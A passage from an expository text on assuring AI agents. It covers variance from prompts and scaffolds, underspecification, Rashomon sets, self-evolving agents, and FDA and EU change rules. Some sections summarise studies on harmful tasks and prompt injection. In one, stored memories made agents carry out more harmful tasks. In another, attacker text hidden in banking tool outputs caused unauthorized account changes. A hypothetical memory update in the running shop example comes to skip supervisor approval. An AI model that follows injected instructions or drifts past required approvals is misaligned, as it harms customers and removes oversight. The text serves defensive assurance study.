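Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, compared two parts of a prompt, the story around the task and the description of the agent's character, or persona, such as "methodical and thorough". They built three text games, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond, with the same four stages and the same four kinds of action (reading, talking, testing and moving). Three models each played seven scenarios of each game three times with each of ten personas, for a total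 of 1,890 sessions.

The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona in how often the agents read, talked and tested. All three models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the crime game, although the underlying decisions were the same. These tendencies were not good strategy on the whole. In two of the three models, talking more in the medical game and testing more in the crime game were both associated with less success.

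The persona mattered a great deal within a single story. In the medical game, one model's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across personas. Version C has only one story, in which a customer wants a refund, so the shop can't conclude from Wang and colleagues' ratio that its wording of the assistant's character is unimportant.

In another study, the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, and calculated how much different factors contributed to the uncertainty of the average rating. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent, disagreement between judges over particular responses for another 16.7 percent, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent.

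Messing's alternative prompts were rewordings that had to keep the same task, scoring rules and answer format, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced the whole setting. Neither result gives a general figure for how much of the variation comes from the prompt. Messing's result also shows that much of the measured variation can come from the grader rather than the system under test.

### Why scaffolds seem to matter less for safety

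A larger study appears to contradict the studies in which scaffolds make a big difference. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put questions from four safety benchmarks to six leading models of February 2026. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and refusing the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras analyzed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers after removing faulty records.

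| Scaffold | What it adds | Change in safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A loop of reasoning and tool use | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model that criticizes the answer | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | A step that splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines them | −7.3 points |

The drop under map-reduce comes partly from the answer format. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the options from the parts the model answered. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models regained 40 to 91 percent of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing. In a separate experiment, switching the same questions from multiple choice to free text changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. With the format held constant, a scaffold that passed on the whole question made almost no difference. It scored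 772 out of 1,100 on the multiple-choice version, the same as asking directly, and 837 on the free-text version, compared with 843 for asking directly.

One reason for the disagreement is that these questions give a scaffold little to do. The model can answer from the text it is given, and it called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with usable records. In the rest, the loop ended after a single answer. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used tasks that require browsing, reading files and running code. On the harder questions, the choice among three scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it halves if those runs are counted as failures. One of the scaffolds also had different tools from the other two, which may account for some of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only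 6 points.

The arithmetic also makes scaffolds look less important in Gringras's study. One scaffold produces an additional unsafe answer in every 14, yet scaffolds account for only 0.5 percent of the variance. Models account for 1.5 percent and the choice of benchmark for 15.1 percent, while 77.6 percent remains unexplained. The scaffolds' share is small because the total variance includes every difference between individual yes/no answers. The four ways of asking gave safe answers 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent of the time, and the variance between those rates is about 0.0009. A yes/no outcome with an average of 74 percent has a variance of about 0.19, so the scaffolds can't explain more than about half a percent of it.

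Bulut's shares leave out task difficulty and most of the chance variation. A similar calculation from Gringras's figures, using only the model (1.5), the scaffold (0.5) and their interaction (0.5), gives shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different scales and tasks, but on this basis scaffolds matter at least as much for safety as for coding.

Averaging across models also hides opposite effects. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8 points, while the average over five models barely changed. The largest difference between scaffolds for one model on one benchmark was 47.5 points. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration they intend to use.

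### When the scaffold makes the decisions

The shares also depend on how the work is divided between model and scaffold. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a benchmark in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold used fixed rules to retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models from different companies both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

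The researchers then left those decisions to the model and compared what it submitted with the correct records. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were necessary. The original scoring checked the submission's form and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones, so it would have missed most of the models' mistakes.

A guard in front of the bank has the same effect on the 100-dollar property. The model's share of the variance is then zero, so the engineer doesn't need to test each new model for this property. But that inference holds only if the scoring is right. If the test checked only whether version C reported following the limit, every model might pass for the wrong reason.

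Much of the behavior that the guard doesn't control depends on the scaffold and the model. Zhang and colleagues found that switching among the four standard scaffolds of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From variances to a number of tests

Unlike the other measures of openness, variances can be used directly to estimate how much testing a claim needs. This is called a design study in generalizability theory. The analyst runs a small pilot, estimates the variances, and calculates how precise a larger test would be.

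Suppose a pilot shows that version C describes the returns policy correctly in 80 percent of conversations. The outcome is yes or no, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from differences between customers' messages, 0.05 from chance and 0.01 from differences between shops' system prompts. If the engineer tests p prompts with m different messages in total, and runs each message r times, the average has a variance of

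0.01/p + 0.10/m + 0.05/(m × r)

and the square root of this is the typical error. What the engineer should do with 1,000 runs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| About one shop | 200 messages, five runs each | 2.3 points |
| About one shop | 1,000 messages, one run each | 1.2 points |
| About all the vendor's shops | 1,000 messages with one shop's prompt | 10 points |
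| About all the vendor's shops | 50 messages with each of 20 shops' prompts | 2.5 points |

The prompt is a fixed factor in a claim about one shop, so its term drops out, but it is a random factor in a claim about all the shops, because the tested prompts represent many others. It accounts for only 6 percent of the variance but causes nearly all the error in the third row, because using more messages cannot average out the peculiarities of a single prompt. A factor with a small share of the variance can therefore require a large change in the testing plan.

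Messing found a similar pattern with the three judges. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would halve the typical error but require nine times as many judgments. Using five prompts and repeating every judgment eight times would reduce the error by only another 5 percent, and would require 120 times as many judgments as one judge with one prompt.

### How much the shares reveal about design time

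The model's 81 percent share on SWE-bench Verified measures how much results change when somebody swaps the model, not how much of an agent's behavior its builders have already fixed. Once the shop has chosen a model and a scaffold, neither varies from one conversation to the next, so both shares are zero for that shop. The customers' messages, the notes in memory and the random draws still vary. To measure how much version C leaves open after release, an engineer would have to hold the model, scaffold and system prompt constant and vary everything else. None of these studies did that for a product in use, and the result would depend on which messages the engineer sampled, as a susceptibility score does.

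When each combination runs only once, an analyst also can't tell a random failure from one that a particular question always triggers. The 77.6 percent that Gringras leaves unexplained contains both, and they need different remedies. If version C misstates the policy at random, the shop can measure how often with more runs. If it does so whenever a customer mentions a gift card, the shop can correct the prompt, and repeating the other messages wastes money.

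Low variance, like zero influence, can also mean that a system is consistently wrong. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to answer questions about astronomy. Its own model would have got 97 percent of them right, but the agent used a weaker specialist model in 99.8 percent of runs, and the average score was 69 percent. Changing the settings made little difference to this mistake, so dividing up the variance would hardly reveal it.

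Rare harms are the most serious problem for assurance. Suppose version C never makes an unapproved payment above 100 dollars in scaffold 1 but does so in one conversation out of 1,000 in scaffold 2. If the engineer tests both equally often, the overall rate is 0.0005 and the total variance is about 0.0005. The variance between the scaffolds is 0.0005², which is only 0.05 percent of the total, even though the scaffold is responsible for every violation. To find the fault, the engineer has to compare the number of violations in each scaffold.

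## Behavior that training and prompts leave unspecified

A system's behavior can be accidental even after a team has chosen the model, prompt and scaffold, because no requirement, data set or test determined it.

Suppose the shop trains a small neural network to check customers' photographs, using past photographs that staff labeled "damaged" or "intact". This photo checker agrees with staff on 90 percent of photographs it hasn't seen before. After training, its weights never change, it has no options, and it always gives the same photograph the same label, so a configuration count scores it at 0 bits, like version A. But if hardly any of the past photographs show glass, its labels for glass vases depend on chance details of its training.

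Underspecification means that the stated requirements allow several behaviors and don't settle which one people want. An engineer can work out what a permissive formal specification allows from its formula. Training data and prompts have no such formula, so researchers have to find the gaps by experiment.

### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that score about the same on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, but developers set it aside for testing.

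One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days D they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. Yet the first predicts that about 15 percent of the population will have the disease at the peak, and the second about 1.5 percent. The starting values given to the fitting program determine which forecast it returns.

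D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training.

| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Typical spread between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
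| The same photographs, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| The same photographs, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| The same photographs, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the altered ones. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16 percent of the ImageNet photographs and 51 percent of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Copies of a larger network trained on much more data disagreed less often, on 6 percent of the ImageNet photographs and 25 percent of the ObjectNet pictures.

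Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while the copies typically differed from one another by only 2.4. Most of the drop was therefore common to all the copies, and underspecification explains only the differences between them. Better training data might fix the shared weakness, but the differences show that part of the behavior learned from the existing data depended on the seed.

### Stress tests

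The method that D'Amour and colleagues used works for any model that developers can retrain:

1. Train several copies, changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as the seed.
2. Confirm that the copies score about the same on held-out data.
3. Give every copy a stress test, which checks a specific behavior that the held-out data doesn't cover.
4. Check whether the copies differ more on the stress test than on the held-out data, whether the held-out scores fail to predict the differences, and whether the differences are too large to be sampling noise.

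A stress test can compare groups within the data, such as glass and clothing for the photo checker. It can use data from a new source, such as a phone whose pictures were not in the training data. Or it can change one detail of an input, for example by mirroring a photograph, and check that the label stays the same.

D'Amour and colleagues tested a network that predicted kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the time of day in the test records, which shouldn't affect a patient's kidneys. Two copies of the network with different seeds both changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out data. So once the developers knew about this choice, they could have settled it without losing accuracy.

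Changing only the seed probably reveals a small part of what training leaves undecided. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Their networks forecast how much share prices would swing from day to day. They trained each combination of four network designs and three optimizers 13 times. Of the 66 comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in average error.

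They then trained networks with different optimizers from identical starting weights, on the same data in the same order. The networks' forecasts differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical error, but the size of their errors differed by less than 0.7 percent. When the researchers used such forecasts to choose shares, the amount of trading varied by up to 58 percent, although risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar. Many developers use a default optimizer without considering such effects. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) call this a conventional choice in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, and distinguish it from intentional choices and from arbitrary ones such as the seed.

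### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film that gives four different views of the same murder. As Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, the term means that many models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best model's:

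R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε}

where F is the set of models under consideration and f₀ is the best of them. Researchers often use a satisfactory reference model in place of the best one, and the right tolerance depends on the application, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set give conflicting answers for the same case. One common measure is ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least one model's answer differs from f₀'s. Another is discrepancy, the largest share of cases on which any single model's answer differs from f₀'s.

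Suppose the shop tests five versions of the photo checker on ten photographs and allows a tolerance of 10 percentage points:

| Version | Photographs it gets wrong | Accuracy | Where it disagrees with the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 90% | – |
| P | 1, 2 | 80% | 1, 2, 10 |
| Q | 3, 10 | 80% | 3 |
| R | 4, 5 | 80% | 4, 5, 10 |
| S | 6, 7, 8 | 70% | Outside the tolerance |

At least one of P, Q and R disagrees with the best version on photographs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, so the ambiguity is 60 percent. No single version disagrees on more than three photographs, so the discrepancy is 30 percent. A tolerance of 20 points would admit version S and raise the ambiguity to 90 percent and the discrepancy to 40 percent.

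With only two possible labels, high accuracy limits discrepancy because two versions can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The discrepancy is therefore at most the sum of their errors, here 10 + 20 = 30 percent. But ambiguity can reach 100 percent even when every version is accurate, if enough versions each make their mistakes on different photographs.

Ambiguity can also differ between groups of people, which a single overall figure would hide. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) used a version of ambiguity for predicted probabilities. In predictions of rearrest, it was 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for Caucasians and 98 percent for Hispanics.

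### Why nobody can list every good model

Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple types of model. Rudin and colleagues describe TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to do this for a nontrivial type. It finds every decision tree below a chosen limit on error and complexity, where a decision tree is a short series of yes/no questions.

A neural network's weights can take a continuous range of values, so infinitely many settings may be equally good, and no known method describes them all. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) calls a complete list infeasible even for multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Researchers usually retrain the network several times instead. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only the good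 models that those training runs reach. Switching off random parts of one trained network takes less computation, because it produces many slightly different versions without retraining.

Adding a model to the set can never lower ambiguity or discrepancy, so a sample gives a lower bound on both. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small but varied samples closely matched the ambiguity of a set of about two million decision trees, and variety mattered more than the number of models. It is unclear whether samples would come as close for large networks, because nobody has the full set to compare them with.

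Retraining is also expensive for large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained only five copies of BERT, which has 340 million weights, and the models behind late-2026 agents are far larger. They adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The adapted copies' judgments all matched people's about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But their correlation with the real gender balance of occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

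### Making the models agree

Developers who find multiplicity can try to remove it. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, trained 25 good models on each of four data sets, covering income, repeat offending, moving house and travel time. Their most effective method finds the two models that disagree most and selects the cases where one gives a clearly higher probability than the other. It shifts the less accurate model's predictions toward the correct answers and the group's average, keeps the change only if the error falls, and repeats the process.

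Two models counted as disagreeing on a case if their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The method cut the average rate of disagreement by 90.5 to 99.8 percent, while accuracy changed by −0.7 to +2.6 percent.

This is useful for a lender that wants to give consistent answers, but Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct a bias that all the models share.

### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

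The shop can't retrain version C's model, but it can write down what it wants, leave some of it out of the prompt, and see what the model does. *What Prompts Don't Say* reports such an experiment. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They drew these from existing prompts, brainstorming and analysis of models' mistakes, and kept those that at least one of three reviewers considered important. Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and every requirement appeared in half of its task's prompts.

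A short program or a language model then checked each answer against all 20 requirements. The language model's verdicts matched a person's in 95.6 percent of the cases the researchers reviewed.

On average, the three models tested met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt omitted it. Yet in 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98 percent of the time. This success depended on the kind of requirement:

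| Omitted requirements | Share that models met by default |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applying to every input | 53.2% |
| Applying only in some situations | 22.9% |

The last row matters most for version C, because rules about split refunds or gift cards apply only in some conversations. Developers were also poor at predicting which requirements they needed to state. Models met 65.2 percent of the requirements from existing prompts even when the researchers left those requirements out of the prompt.

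Behavior that the prompt didn't specify was also less stable across model updates. The researchers compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Of the omitted requirements, 5.9 percent lost more than 20 points of accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One minor update made GPT-4o 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

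Stating every requirement in the prompt made models less reliable at meeting them. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining code to beginners and describing its error handling, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. Removing detail can even help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 solved a programming problem only after the researchers made the problem's description less specific.

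Choosing which requirements to state in the prompt worked better. One program searched for a good combination of requirements to include, which raised Llama 3.3's average accuracy by 3.8 percent and made prompts 41 to 45 percent shorter. A prompt can therefore improve while stating fewer requirements, as long as someone keeps testing the ones it leaves out.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may follow longer lists. The researchers found similar patterns in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and with the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

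### Finding a requirement nobody has thought of

Developers often discover a missing requirement only when they read an answer that breaks it. *What Prompts Don't Say* gives a formula for the number of answers they need to read:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

Here s is the desired chance of discovering the requirement, p₁ is the share of inputs to which it applies, p₂ is the share of those inputs on which the model breaks it, and p₃ is the chance that the reader notices. If the requirement applies to 20 percent of inputs, the model breaks it half the time and the reader always notices, the reader needs to read 29 answers for a 95 percent chance of discovering it. For split refunds, the shop might have p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.5 and p₃ = 0.5, and would then have to read 1,197 conversations for the same chance.

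Running the same prompt repeatedly may not reveal the gap either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and collected ten programs for each. The programs varied more than those for complete descriptions, but for 50 to 73 percent of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test set, the researchers found no difference in behavior among the ten. All ten followed the same interpretation, so comparing them would not show that the description allowed others.

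Models often don't request missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions after removing the detail that identified what each question was about. The models requested clarification or declined to answer only 33.7 percent of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from 59.9 to 31.8 percent. Requesting clarification helps when the user knows the answer. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that getting models to request the missing information raised their success on one set of incomplete programming tasks by 33 points. Version C could ask a customer which item arrived broken, but the customer can't tell it the shop's policy on split refunds.

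### Undecided behavior and the work of assurance

Retraining and omitting requirements can both reveal arbitrary behavior in a system that has no open options. The photo checker scores 0 bits, yet its ambiguity could be 60 percent. Whether high ambiguity makes the system harder to assure depends on the claim. If a vendor claims that every copy it trains will recognize cracked glass, the engineer has to test many copies, because results from one are weak evidence about the next. If the claim covers only the copy that the shop uses, the engineer can test that copy on labeled photographs of glass. Disagreement among the other copies doesn't change how many photographs the test needs, but it helps the engineer decide what to photograph, because a good held-out score is weak evidence for the kinds of photographs on which equally good copies disagree.

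Measuring ambiguity requires repeated training, which only the developer of version C's model could do. Testing omitted requirements requires a list of the ones that matter and a reliable check for each, and it can't reveal a requirement missing from the list. The study of 60 requirements used more than 1.5 million calls to language models, mostly to check answers.

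## Learning and modification after release

The photo checker's weights never change after training, so an engineer who tests it today and next year tests the same program. Version C does change, because its memory gains notes from each conversation and the model's developer may retrain the model.

When a shop's manager configures version B, the manager picks one of 20 valid configurations, and an engineer could have tested or verified all 20 before release. Learning, by contrast, replaces the tested system with a new one that may not have existed, even as an option, when the engineer ran the tests. The earlier results support a claim about the new system only if the engineer has a reason to think that the changes don't affect the property in question.

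Some systems that change while running only choose among configurations. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) describes systems with a feedback loop that monitors operating conditions, plans alternative configurations and switches to one that meets the system's goals. If engineers can describe all the configurations in advance, this is an ordinary open choice bound at run time, and a proof that covers every configuration still applies. Unexpected changes are harder to handle. Over 70 percent of the researchers surveyed believed that engineers could build self-adaptive systems to cope with them, but the survey did not demonstrate that this is possible.

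### An agent as a series of systems

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey agents that change through their own experience. They write the agent at step t as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where Θ is the model's parameters (its weights), M is the memory, T is the tools and skills, and W is the workflow, which includes how work passes between several agents. One step of the process goes like this:

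1. The agent works on a task, and the software records what happened.
2. The software collects feedback on the result.
3. An update procedure turns the record and the feedback into candidate changes.
4. A selection rule picks one of the candidates or leaves the agent as it is.
5. The software applies the change, which produces Aₜ₊₁.

A change to any of the four parts can alter later behavior, so freezing the weights doesn't freeze the agent.

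Suppose a supervisor approves a 130-dollar refund for a broken lamp, and version C's scaffold saves a true and harmless note about it. A later update condenses several such notes into "supervisors approve refunds for broken lamps", and another update turns that sentence into a workflow that skips the supervisor. The system now treats past approvals as permission for new refunds, even though nobody attacked it or entered false information.

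Chen and colleagues call the general problem state-transition safety. A safety property has to hold through each update and each later use of what the update stored. They also distinguish permission to store something from authority to act on it. For example, the scaffold may be allowed to keep the note about the lamp but not to treat it as an approval.

### Less safe after harmless experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless memories can make an agent less safe. The agents did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored short lessons from those tasks. For each new task, the software retrieved the most relevant lessons and added them to the prompt, while the weights of all seven models stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how often the agents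 carried them out.

| Model | Harmful web tasks, before and after | Harmful household tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

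On a third benchmark the increases were smaller, from 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points, but every model got worse on all three.

In this first experiment, the memory was complete before the safety test began. In a second, the agents kept adding to their memory, and the researchers tested their safety every 20 steps. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose sharply early on and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and safety continued to decline in longer runs of about 800 steps.

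GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful web tasks at the start, 51 percent with the memories, and 38 percent when Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, so the longer prompt was not the main cause of the increase. Their explanation is that memories of ordinary tasks describe how to get things done but never when to refuse. Adding memories of refused requests largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

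Version C could plausibly develop the same tendency. Most refund requests are legitimate, so after a few weeks its memory would consist mainly of refunds it had paid. The experiments didn't test refunds, though, and the models they used are at least a year old, so the size of the effect in a current product is uncertain.

The speed of the change is a practical problem. If version C serves 10,000 customers a day and each conversation adds a note, 20 steps take less than three minutes. A shop that tests its assistant once a week could run the changed version for most of a week before noticing.

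### Better at the job, more exposed to attack

An agent can also get better at its work and easier to exploit at the same time. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) let an agent learn from harmless tasks in a simulated online bank, then tested it on ordinary tasks and on tasks where an attacker had hidden instructions in text that the banking tools return. The learning methods included SkillOpt, which edits the agent's instruction document, and ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from successes and failures.

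| | Before learning | After SkillOpt | After ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Attacker's text reached the model | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Attack succeeded once the text reached the model | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Attack succeeded, all attacked runs | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Unauthorized change to an account | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

No attack succeeded unless the attacker's text reached the model, so the fourth row is the product of the two above it. For SkillOpt, that is 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530. The agent had become slightly better at resisting the attacker's instructions, but it encountered them more often. It had learned to inspect past transactions and files before acting, which helped with ordinary tasks but also led it to the attacker's text. ReasoningBank improved the agent's work even more without this side effect, so learning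 doesn't have to make an agent less secure.

The same method can also produce different successors. Li and Zhu repeated the whole learning process three times from the same starting agent. With SkillOpt, ordinary performance, exposure and unauthorized changes increased every time, but the attack success rate rose in two runs and fell by 7.4 points in the other. A test of one successor is therefore weak evidence about what the method will produce next time.

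A third method, Agent Workflow Memory, shows why a security score is not enough on its own. Its learned text included an action format that didn't work with the bank's tools. The agent completed 31.9 percent of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded in 19.5 percent of runs, mostly because the agent rarely got far enough to read the attacker's text. When the researchers removed the faulty format, the agent completed 75.6 percent of tasks and attacks succeeded in 57.5 percent of runs.

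### Choosing which updates to keep

The obvious safeguard is to test each update before accepting it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured how well this works for agents that learn to trade in a simulated market. At each of five updates, the agent proposed new versions of its skill document, and an acceptance rule determined whether one was saved, based on a quick validation test. The researchers then tested every version on tasks not used in that decision.

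| | Lenient acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with the later test | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted an update that made the agent worse | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed a better update | 0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards accepted an update only if it improved results on new cases and did not worsen them on old ones. They halved the rate of harmful updates by accepting far fewer updates, not by selecting the helpful ones more accurately. Trading results are noisy, so validation may work better where answers are clearly right or wrong, such as whether a refund was within the limit.

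Averages can also hide the damage that an update does. Lin and colleagues taught agents one kind of task, then three unrelated kinds, and tested the first again. Performance fell slightly less often with SkillOpt (20.8 percent of cases) than without learning (23.6 percent), but the worst losses were larger, averaging 12.7 points in the worst tenth of cases compared with 7.5 without learning.

The agents were also poor at giving up old rules. When the market's behavior changed, no method produced a statistically reliable improvement in how well they adapted. So if a shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, notes about the old rule may still affect version C's answers after someone corrects the system prompt.

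### Counting changes

An engineer could count the number of changes, measure their size, or describe the range of changes that the system allows.

The number of changes can predict the amount of testing when each new version needs its own test. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a payment fault that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000, the shop needs log(0.05) / log(0.999), or 2,995 conversations. (The earlier figure of 3,688 was higher because it covered the chance of missing either class, safe or unsafe.) Suppose version C's memory changes every night, and the shop wants a 95 percent chance of catching every such fault in all 365 versions that year. Dividing the 5 percent chance of a miss equally among the versions gives about 8,900 conversations a night, or 3.2 million a year.

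That prediction fails if the shop can protect the property from the changes. If a guard in front of the bank enforces the 100-dollar limit, the shop doesn't need to test the limit every night, provided that no update can alter the guard or add another route to the money. The number of changes also doesn't show how much behavior has shifted, since much of the decline that Zhao and colleagues measured came in the first steps.

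Size is an even worse guide. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the skill documents grew under every method, but performance improved under some methods and fell below the starting agent's under others. In Li and Zhu's bank, removing a faulty format almost tripled the attack success rate, although the learned workflow stayed the same.

The allowed range is more useful because an engineer can sometimes assure all of it in advance. For example, the shop could let version C's memory store only a customer's preferred language and past order numbers, so the note about the lamp could never become a rule. Engineers can also use induction, as in the railway proofs. If a property holds at the start and no permitted update can break it, it holds after any number of updates. Nobody knows how to define a range of updates that would preserve a property like good judgment about broken vases.

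### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates changes to medical devices that use AI partly according to the range of those changes. By default, a manufacturer generally has to submit a new application when a software change could significantly affect the device's safety and effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months might have to apply each time.

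A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get such changes authorized together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The second part, the modification protocol, covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for each modification, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

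Suppose a company sells a program that looks for signs of skin cancer in phone photographs. The company might state in its plan that it will retrain the program for new phone cameras. The protocol might require 5,000 new photographs with confirmed diagnoses and forbid release if the retrained program finds fewer than 95 percent of the cancers. The impact assessment might cover whether training on new cameras could make the program worse with old ones, and how the company would detect this.

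If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release a version for a new camera without another submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that this holds only if the company makes the changes exactly as authorized. A version that finds 93 percent of the cancers fails the protocol, so the plan doesn't cover it. The plan also doesn't cover a version that diagnoses eczema as well. Adding that diagnosis would need a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and it very likely could.

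Like a limited variability language, the FDA's approach makes later changes easier to assure by restricting their kind rather than their number. The company could retrain for three cameras or 30 under the same plan. Because the FDA relies on the protocol instead of reviewing each successor, the protocol's test has to predict how the program will perform in use. Lin and colleagues' 56 percent is a reason for caution, although a manufacturer can use a much larger and more carefully chosen test than a trading agent's quick check. The manufacturer must also describe the changes before making them, which is feasible for planned retraining but much harder for an agent whose next update depends on what its next customer writes.

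### A compute threshold for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model certain duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Other companies often modify these models, so the European Commission had to explain when a modifier becomes a provider too, and its answer depends on the size of the change.

Under the European Commission's current *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

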